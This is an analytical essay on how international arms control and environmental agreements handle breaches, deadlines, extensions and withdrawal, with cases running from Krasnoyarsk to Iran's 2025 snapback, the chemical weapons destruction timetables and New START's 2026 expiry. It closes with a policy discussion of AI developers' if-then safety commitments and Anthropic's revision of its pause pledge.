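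In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, which destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States sought UN sanctions and considered bombing the nuclear complex, while North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter reopened the talks. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders. The Security Council had not imposed any over the nuclear programme, so the credit must belong largely to the threat of sanctions.

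The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT the next month. The Board referred the case again in February 2003, but China and Russia opposed penalties and the Council did nothing.

On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, with China and Russia voting in favor. By then sanctions could penalize North Korea for having a bomb but could not prevent it from getting one.

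### Iran from the first referral to the end of 2026

An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Investigations followed, and Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council first ordered Iran to halt certain work and, when Iran refused, imposed the first in a series of sanctions in December 2006.

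The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear work. The Council endorsed it unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. Britain, France and Germany formally accused Iran of breaking its commitments in January 2020, but waited more than five years to use the deal's main penalty.

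On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear plants on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the IAEA report that Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

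The three European governments started the procedure to restore UN sanctions on 28 August. Twelve days later, Iran and IAEA head Rafael Grossi agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The sanctions returned anyway on 27 September. Inspectors went back to many of the undamaged plants that autumn (IAEA, 2025). But on 20 November the IAEA's Board demanded information about Iran's uranium and the damaged sites, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

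A new war began on 28 February 2026 and halted field inspections. When they resumed in June, they covered only the power station at Bushehr, according to Mehr News' *گروسی* (2026). On 9 September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran's foreign ministry blamed the problem on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks explain much of the dispute over the bombed sites, but the June 2025 finding concerned uranium traces that the agency had been investigating for years.

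By November 2026 inspectors still had no access to any plant except Bushehr. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It could not verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but 17 months had passed since it last knew where all of it was. This does not show that Iran has diverted the uranium, and Grossi told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants.

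On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He also suggested that the agency's request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whether or not he was sincere, a future attacker would learn from an inspector's report on a bombed tunnel whether to use a larger bomb.

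### How snapback reversed the vote

In August 2025 the European governments used a procedure called snapback, under which suspended penalties return automatically unless there is a decision to stop them. Any participant in the 2015 deal could tell the Security Council that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended.

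The rule changed who had to win the vote. To impose new sanctions, the European governments would normally have needed nine votes and the consent of Russia and China. Under snapback, it was Iran's supporters who needed nine votes, to continue sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that they got four, with nine against and two abstentions. Even with nine, they would have needed the consent of Britain, France and the United States, because any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains.

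Snapback took 30 days from notification to sanctions, compared with more than ten months between the referral and the first sanctions in 2006. It legally revived an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on Iran's missile programme. The threat may also have helped produce the Cairo agreement, since Iran signed it during the 30 days. But Iran did not meet the European governments' conditions for extending the deadline, which included full cooperation with inspectors and serious talks.

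After the sanctions returned, their enforcement depended on ordinary votes. Russia and China said the procedure was invalid and that all the measures had expired on 18 October 2025. The sanctions committee could not work because Council members had not agreed on a chair. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to monitor violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members supported it. The panel had never had any approved members, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

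The negotiators had therefore ensured that a veto could not block the return of the sanctions, but it could still block their monitoring. In 2015 they could have provided for a chair and a list of experts, with a mandate that would continue unless the Council voted to end it. Even that would not have made Russia or China search Iranian cargo. After Russia ended the similar panel on North Korea in 2024, a group of governments began monitoring those sanctions. France is considering how to enforce the sanctions on Iran.

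The deal also left room for argument about who could use snapback. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger it, claiming that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Nearly all the other members rejected the claim. Russia and China later used the American withdrawal as their main argument against the European attempt. Iran had no equivalent remedy when the United States restored its own sanctions in 2018. It could complain to the other participants or reduce its own compliance, and it eventually did both. Third parties find a penalty that only one side can use less persuasive when that side has also failed to keep its commitments.

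It is hard to judge how snapback affected Iran's decisions. American sanctions had already cut off much of its trade, so UN sanctions added less than they would have in 2015. Two wars gave Iran other reasons to keep inspectors out. Snapback did not restore access, but we cannot know whether Iran would have opened the sites without it.

### Where the time went

The table counts the months between the main dates in each case. It treats the two Iranian disputes separately.

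| Case | First evidence | Finding | First major consequence | Evidence to finding | Finding to consequence | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | July 1983 | February 1985 | August 1988: no new treaty while the radar stands | 19 | 42 | 61 |
| 9M729 | May 2013 | July 2014 | February 2019: United States suspends the treaty | 14 | 55 | 69 |
| North Korea | July 1992 | April 1993 | October 2006: UN sanctions | 9 | 162 | 171 |
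| Iran, undeclared work | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006: UN sanctions | 37 | 15 | 52 |
| Iran, 2015 deal | July 2019 | January 2020 | September 2025: snapback | 6 | 68 | 74 |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. American officials reportedly suspected the 9M729 by late 2011, and counting from then would add about a year and a half. The date for North Korea's first evidence is approximate, and the table leaves out smaller penalties, such as the loss of IAEA technical aid in 1994. But no reasonable choice of dates would bring any total close to the six weeks that the weapons plant's neighbour allowed for argument and sanctions.

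In every case except the first Iranian one, most of the delay came after the finding of a breach. An instant finding in those four cases would have removed 48 of the 375 months of delay, or about 13%. Governments mostly knew of the breach, or were prepared to say they did, and then spent years deciding how to respond.

The harm depended on what the violator could finish in that time. The Soviet Union had an unfinished radar after 61 months, Russia had several missile units in service after 69 months, and North Korea had a bomb.

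### Automatic penalties or discretion

These delays are the best argument for automatic penalties. A government that discovers a breach has a commitment problem of its own, because punishment may disrupt trade, anger allies or spoil other negotiations. Iklé expected the injured country to hesitate for such reasons. If the penalty takes effect unless someone stops it, the violator can no longer count on this hesitation. Snapback cut the last stage to 30 days, but governments still had to decide to start it, and that decision took most of the 68 months.

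An automatic penalty also means that no single state has to lead. Roberts observed that enforcement of multilateral treaties depended heavily on the United States, which took only occasional interest. With an automatic penalty, a small state that suspects its neighbour does not have to persuade a great power to act first.

But a rule that reacts to every alarm will punish innocent parties. Suppose a penalty on a real violator does good worth B, and one on an innocent state does harm worth C. If a share q of alarms is real, an automatic penalty is worthwhile only if

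qB ≥ (1 − q)C.

At the plant handling 800 kg of plutonium a year, about one accounting alarm in 12 was real, so B would have to be at least 11 times C. At the plant handling 200 kg, about half the alarms were real, so B would only have to match C. The same penalty could therefore be justified at the smaller plant but not at the larger one.

A more serious objection to automatic penalties is that they risk escalation. North Korea had threatened war over sanctions in 1994, and an automatic penalty would have tested that threat when the United States was already considering air strikes. The threat may have been empty, but discretion gave Carter time to reopen talks, which led to an eight-year freeze on the plutonium plants. If the 1985 finding on the Krasnoyarsk radar had automatically ended the ABM Treaty, it might have prevented the INF Treaty two years later. The actual response was slow,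 but it got the radar removed.

Imposing a penalty can also remove the leverage that came from threatening it. Before September 2025, the European governments could offer Iran continued relief from UN sanctions. After the sanctions returned, they could offer only to lift them again, and Russia and China already said the sanctions did not exist. When the Board referred Iran to the Council a year later, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the step "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A violator with nothing left to lose may also respond by removing inspectors, which can deprive the other side of its best source of information.

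These objections are weaker against automatic penalties for missed deadlines than against automatic penalties for suspicious measurements. An accounting alarm may be a measurement error, but it is easy to establish whether a plant was dismantled by 1 January. A refusal to admit inspectors is nearly as easy to establish. It may have an innocent motive, as Iraq's fear of a coup showed, but an agreement can still make the refusal a breach. Reversible penalties, such as freezing a payment, are also safer to automate than irreversible ones, such as an air strike, because a mistake does less harm.

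The agreement on the weapons plant could combine these points. If the government misses its step on 9 October, the neighbour may stop withdrawing troops the next day, and inspectors may enter within 48 hours. If the step is still incomplete on 23 October, the foreign bank hands over the deposit of 100 unless two of three named countries vote to delay the payment. The neighbour's government would still decide for itself whether to send troops back to the border, because sending them by mistake could start a war. The government would lose its deposit ten weeks before 1 January, so it would still have time to change its mind, and the neighbour would have time to move its troops.

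## Deadlines, extensions and withdrawal

The three countries that could vote to delay the weapons plant's penalty would have to judge whether a government was in real difficulty or stalling. Members of earlier treaties have had to do the same. The table compares seven cases, using the original due dates.

| Commitment | Due | Finished | Late by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty: destroy banned missiles | 1 June 1991 | May 1991 | On time |
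| Albania: destroy chemical weapons | 29 April 2007 | July 2007 | 2 months |
| South Korea: the same | 29 April 2007 | July 2008 | 1 year 2 months |
| India: the same | 29 April 2007 | March 2009 | 1 year 11 months |
| Russia: the same | 29 April 2007 | September 2017 | 10 years 5 months |
| United States: the same | 29 April 2007 | July 2023 | 16 years 2 months |
| Syria: ship declared chemicals abroad | 5 February 2014 | June 2014 | 4½ months |

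The two countries with the largest chemical weapons stockpiles missed their deadlines by far the longest, yet neither was penalized. Syria was only a few months late, but it had not declared all its weapons.

### Staged targets for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its timetable, set out in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, gave countries with chemical weapons two years from that date to test their first destruction plant. They had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and mustard, within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. The 1% target mainly showed whether a country had a working plant. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, did not open one until the end of 2002 and reached 1% three years late.

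A state that expected to miss an interim target had to ask for more time at least 180 days in advance, explain the problem and show how it would meet the next target. The extension did not change the next target or the final date. To postpone the final date, a state had to apply a year ahead with a detailed plan. The conference of all members decided, and could grant only the minimum extension necessary, up to five years. Meanwhile, the state could not move weapons out of storage except to destroy them, and could not replace old chemicals with fresh ones.

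These rules worked as intended for India and South Korea, which had each declared roughly 2,000 tonnes. OPCW's *Request by India for an Extension of the Deadline* (2006) gave India until 28 April 2009 and attached reporting conditions. India finished a month early, and South Korea finished more than five months before its own extended deadline. Albania never asked for an extension. Two days before its deadline, it announced that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out, according to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

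Russia and the United States both received the maximum extension, to 29 April 2012. But the Pentagon had told Congress in April 2006 that it did not expect to finish by then. Because the rules allowed no later date, the United States requested one that it expected to miss. An absolute limit can discourage repeated requests for more time, but it can also make states less honest in their official plans.

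By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed 60% of its most dangerous chemicals and the United States 90%, according to OPCW. A year earlier, the figures were 49% and 83%. At that pace, Russia would have finished in 2015 and the United States in 2013. The American estimate would have been ten years too early, because the remaining 10% was at two depots, in Colorado and Kentucky, without working destruction plants. Residents had opposed incinerators, and Congress had told the army to develop another method. The Kentucky plant did not start destroying weapons until 2019. A target date for opening each plant would have exposed the problem much earlier than the percentages did.

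### Why the other members accepted the delay

In December 2011 the convention's members decided what would happen if Russia, the United States and Libya missed the extended deadline. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) required them to finish "in the shortest time possible" and to name their own completion dates. They had to report progress at every regular council session and invite council representatives to visit their plants. The organisation's head had to report separately, using information from inspectors on site. The late states continued to pay for the destruction and its verification.

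Iran voted against the decision. Its ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". Iran wanted the members to report it to the United Nations and set a short, fixed limit for the remaining work. His legal argument in 2011 was strong, since under the convention an extension may "in no case" go beyond 15 years. The decision did not use the term "non-compliance" and attributed the delay to reasons unrelated to the states' commitment. In November 2026, Gharibabadi ruled out inspections of Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

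The members had few attractive alternatives. They could have amended the convention, but that risked reopening other parts of it. They could also have suspended the late states' rights or gone to the Security Council, where Russia and the United States have vetoes. The executive council did not consider such sanctions viable. Driving the two countries out of the convention would also have removed inspectors from the largest remaining stockpiles.

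But power alone doesn't explain the leniency, because Albania and Libya escaped penalties too. Libya's main destruction unit broke down in February 2011. Civil war followed, and UN sanctions kept out parts for its disposal plants. Most governments blamed the Russian and American overruns on technical and economic problems, according to CBW Events. The evidence supported this view, since both countries had declared their weapons and were destroying them under inspection. A three-month delay at the weapons plant could give its owner a first bomb, whereas Russia had fewer chemical weapons after each year of delay.

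Before the vote, the United States used its *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties* to promise the extra transparency needed to give other members confidence in its programme. There is little sign that the reports and visits sped up the work. Russia named December 2015 as its completion date, later moved it to 2020 and finished between those dates. The United States named September 2023 and finished two months early. Openness mainly helped the other members see that neither country was using the delay to keep its weapons.

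Foreign money probably sped up the destruction of chemical weapons in Russia, which had struggled to pay for plants in the 1990s. Germany helped fund the first one, and the United States spent about $1 billion on another at Shchuchye, in western Siberia. In 2002 the G8 governments pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for projects that included chemical weapons destruction. But aid also exposed the timetable to foreign politics. Congress held back money for Shchuchye for about two years, partly because it doubted that Russia had declared all its weapons.

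### Why the missile deadline held

The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy the missiles it covered, and both finished in May 1991, weeks before the deadline. The treaty required them to destroy the shorter-range missiles within 18 months. It also set an interim limit on the longer-range missiles after 29 months, so the two countries could not leave most of the work until the last weeks.

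The task was also much easier than destroying chemical weapons. Crews could burn a missile's motor, blow it up or crush the casing, and each side could destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months. Before destroying a missile, the owner could remove and keep the nuclear material and guidance system. Destroying a leaking sarin shell requires a specially designed plant, and people must be willing to live near it.

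The INF Treaty's negotiators chose a task that both governments knew how to do and wanted done, so the treaty does not show that short deadlines generally produce faster work. The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators set a ten-year deadline but underestimated the main obstacles, which were local opposition and untested methods. In 2011 the OPCW director-general said that the major owners of chemical weapons were late for reasons nobody had anticipated during the negotiations.

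### Syria's short timetable

Syria had even less time. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons by mid-2014. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November 2013, ship its most dangerous chemicals abroad by 31 December, and ship the rest by 5 February 2014.

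The first shipment of Syria's chemicals left on 7 January 2014 and the last on 23 June. Syria blamed the civil war for the delay, while American officials accused it of stalling. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea that summer, and plants in several countries had destroyed the rest by January 2016. Syria was able to give up about 1,300 tonnes in nine months largely because it did not have to build its own destruction plants. Other governments supplied the ships and the money, and the threat of force gave President Bashar al-Assad a reason to cooperate.

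However, the deadlines covered only what Syria had declared. Inspectors spent the following decade asking about gaps in the declaration and could never confirm it. Assad's forces used sarin again in 2017 at Khan Shaykhun, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). If the plan had also set a date for resolving questions about the declaration, and kept some of the penalties in force until then, Syria would have gained less by eliminating what it had declared.

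Assad's fall in December 2024 let inspectors into places they had not been able to enter. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to The Washington Times (2026). In June the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions to Syria's declaration, as Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports. The other members restored Syria's rights in the organisation on 9 July.

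In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the bombs were classed as unfilled munitions. A British diplomat said the finds disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. But empty bombs could date from before 2013, so they are better evidence of concealment than of later production. The 2017 sarin attack is stronger evidence that Assad kept a working capability.

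The work was still going on at the end of 2026. In early November inspectors identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. On 26 November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under the organisation's verification, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). Landmines, damaged buildings and missing records will slow the search for the rest. The 2013–14 operation was probably still worthwhile, since it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war, but it would have been a mistake to treat the last shipment as proof that Syria had no more.

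### Phasing out CFCs

The Montreal Protocol set later deadlines for poorer countries from the start. After the parties tightened it in the early 1990s, rich countries had to stop producing and using new chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year had until 2010, but they had to freeze their use in 1999 at its 1995–97 average, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85% by 2007. A country that had averaged 1,000 tonnes a year could therefore use 500 in 2005, 150 in 2007 and none in 2010, apart from narrow exemptions such as asthma inhalers.

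Rich countries also pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It has received more than $4 billion since 1991. A committee with equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries decides how to spend it. Under many of the Fund's agreements, a country gets the next instalment only after independent checks show that it has met the previous target, and it loses a set sum for each tonne over the limit. This gives governments a reason to meet every target, not just the final one.

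A country that falls behind can report itself to a committee of ten parties, which works out a plan with new dates. The full meeting of the parties then decides whether to accept the plan, and can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline and asked for more time. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and international funds helped its factories convert. Donors later offered $19 million to end the remaining production, which Russia shut down in December 2000, nearly five years late.

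Rich countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide farmers use on soil, by 2005. A government could request an exemption for crops that had no workable alternative. A technical panel reviewed the evidence, and the parties to the treaty decided. The amount allowed to the United States fell from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 235 in 2016. American farmers got more than ten extra years, but the amount they could justify shrank as alternatives improved.

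### The CFC-11 that appeared after the ban

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. If only old foam and equipment were still leaking it, the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, higher than in 2002–2012. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the rise, so they concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

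The global average could not show where the CFC-11 came from. Matthew Rigby and colleagues therefore used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the winds that carried air to them. In 2019 they estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The source of the rest remained uncertain because many other industrial regions had no station close enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam companies admitted using CFC-11.

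China closed illegal producers and tightened its inspections, though it reported finding only small amounts of the gas. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China also returned to about their earlier level. The other parties never formally found China in breach. Publicity and pressure seem to have been enough, probably because the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting small foam companies.

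The case shows the value of a measurement that does not depend on the suspected party's records. The fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production, and the official figures suggested success. But detection took about five years, even though scientists were measuring the gas throughout. Much of the new CFC-11 had gone into foam that will leak for decades, so ending production could not undo all the harm.

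### Leaving with notice

A party can also escape a commitment by withdrawing. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice, as did New START, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The ABM and INF treaties required six months, while a party to the Montreal Protocol must give a year's notice. The arms treaties also require a departing state to name the extraordinary events that have endangered its interests, but the state itself judges whether they have done so.

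Notice helps only if the other parties can use the time. Let N be the notice period, T the time the departing state needs after it leaves to finish a weapon, and R the time the others need to protect themselves. They are safe if

N + T ≥ R.

Suppose the neighbouring country needs 20 weeks to rebuild its border defences, and the agreement requires 13 weeks' notice. If the government has shut the weapons plant but kept its machines, it needs another 13 weeks after the notice period to make the material, so the neighbour has six weeks to spare. If the government may store nearly finished material, it might need only two weeks, and the neighbour would be five weeks too late. Removing material and machines can therefore protect the neighbour better than a longer notice period, which the government could ignore anyway.

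Withdrawal is most tempting after a state has collected the benefits of membership. A member of the NPT can obtain nuclear technology openly and then leave, as North Korea did after years of secret work. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged suppliers to demand the right to take back what they had provided. But a reactor is hard to recover from an unwilling government. Supplying a benefit in instalments is safer, as Russia does at Iran's Bushehr power station, where it provides the fuel and has a contract to take it back after use.

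States also leave agreements that the other side is keeping. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He cites the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, and argues that many governments now doubt whether the United States is a trustworthy negotiating partner. Lawful withdrawal is more honest than secret cheating, but it can leave the other side just as exposed if that side has already carried out its part.

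### How New START ran out

New START expired without either country withdrawing. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five more. In late 2020 President Trump offered a shorter extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed to the full five years. Extension had become a subject of bargaining, and the treaty survived mainly because the US administration changed before it was due to expire.

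Russia and the United States paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response. The treaty had a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension. By suspending, Russia ended the checks while still promising to respect the treaty's limits.

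The American government later judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The government based its assessment on national technical means. Warhead counts by inspectors would have given firmer evidence, though even 18 visits a year would not have proved the total.

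In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that an extension would not have been in American interests even if it had been legally possible. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports his objection that the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China, which has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, refuses to accept such limits.

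Nothing has replaced New START's inspections and data exchange. The United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military talks, which can help in a crisis but do not reveal how many warheads either side has deployed. Six months after the treaty expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no arms control dialogue. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no concrete agreement on nuclear arms, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow to notify each other of missile launches did not depend on New START, but it does not limit weapons.

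Each government now relies mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that states could agree to make this monitoring easier, for instance by letting each other count missile launchers and bombers by satellite. This would not require inspectors, whom neither government is likely to accept soon. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, and adding warheads to existing missiles is one of the quickest ways to expand an arsenal.

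Breakout is a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability. New START guarded against it by limiting launchers in storage as well as those in service. Now that those limits are gone, the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines would take many months, and refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. Russia could also load bombers quickly, and could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double, although it considers a full expansion unlikely.

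A treaty with no end date can still end through withdrawal, as the ABM and INF treaties did. But a government that withdraws must act openly, give notice and explain its reasons, while New START expired without either party having to act. A better default would keep the limits and checks in place until the parties agree on a successor or one of them gives notice to leave. A state may refuse this if it wants an end date to improve its bargaining position.

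### Telling a justified delay from an evasion

Suppose the weapons plant's government asks in November for three more months to drain its tanks safely. Charging a fee for the delay may deter the wrong applicants. If the extra time is worth 15 to an honest government and 60 to a cheating one, a fee of 20 deters only the honest one. It would work better to require that the plant make no new material and that inspectors be stationed inside. These requirements might reduce the value of the delay by 2 for the honest government and by the full 60 for the cheating one.

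The chemical weapons rules removed some of the benefit of delay, because owners could not use the extra time to move or renew their stocks. Such conditions cannot remove every benefit, since a state that keeps an old weapon for another year can still use it. A fee is still useful against simple neglect, where the late party gains little from the delay but finds other work more urgent. The fee should rise each month so that a second extension costs more than the first.

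Interim milestones help only if they cover the parts of the work most likely to delay it. For the plant, these might be a signed contract to take the material, trained crews and a tested system for draining the tanks. The government should have to show contracts, spending and staff records, not just promises. This evidence can show that a government made a real effort even if it finished late, or that it did nothing until October and then discovered a safety problem.

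An offer of outside help can provide further evidence of whether a government is honest. Suppose the three countries think the government is as likely to be honest as cheating, and they offer to pay for engineers who would speed up the closure. If 90% of honest governments would accept and only 20% of cheating ones would, acceptance raises the estimated chance of honesty from 50% to about 82%, and refusal lowers it to about 11%. The estimate would shift less if an honest government had military secrets at the site and feared foreign engineers, as Iraq feared inspectors.

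The late party should not decide its own case, and neither should the neighbour, which may want the deposit. But judges independent of both are not enough if they always prefer to avoid a quarrel. Requiring two of the three countries to vote for a delay already makes refusal the default, and any extension should also end automatically on a stated date. The three countries could allow more time to drain the tanks without changing the date for removing the machines, as the chemical weapons rules did with interim targets. If the government then missed the removal date as well, it would lose the deposit without another vote.

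## Promises by AI developers and what backs them

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments about dangerous models, in which a developer names a capability threshold and the safeguard or pause required when a model reaches it. Anthropic published a policy built on such commitments in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). A capability threshold suited the problem better than a deadline because nobody in 2023 knew when a model would first be able to help someone build a biological weapon.

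### Inside one commitment

ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* records one of these pairs from an earlier version of the policy. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to apply its "ASL-3" standards. These protect against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

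Anthropic's own specialists assess whether a model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. The policy imposes no fine and requires no deposit, so a breach would mainly damage Anthropic's reputation and its staff's trust.

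Even so, Anthropic carried out this commitment in May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models. It could do this alone and at a reasonable cost, so the case doesn't show what the company would do if keeping a commitment required it to stop work.

Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials end. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same weakness in a proposed framework for regulating advanced AI. The framework's drafters left the tests for several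 dangers to a government institute, which would develop them later with the companies it would evaluate.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under this policy, the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced the 2025 text on 24 February 2026.

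| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main promise** | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Company plans that do not depend on rivals, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| **Safeguards for future models** | Sets of required controls | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |

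Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic believes it has lost its "significant lead". If it were four months ahead and its rivals kept up their pace, it would have to delay for at most about four months. Second, if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

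Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate in the United States had moved against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for more capable models alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

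In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must get an outside review of it. These measures make the company's reasoning easier to check, but the roadmap's goals are explicitly not hard commitments.

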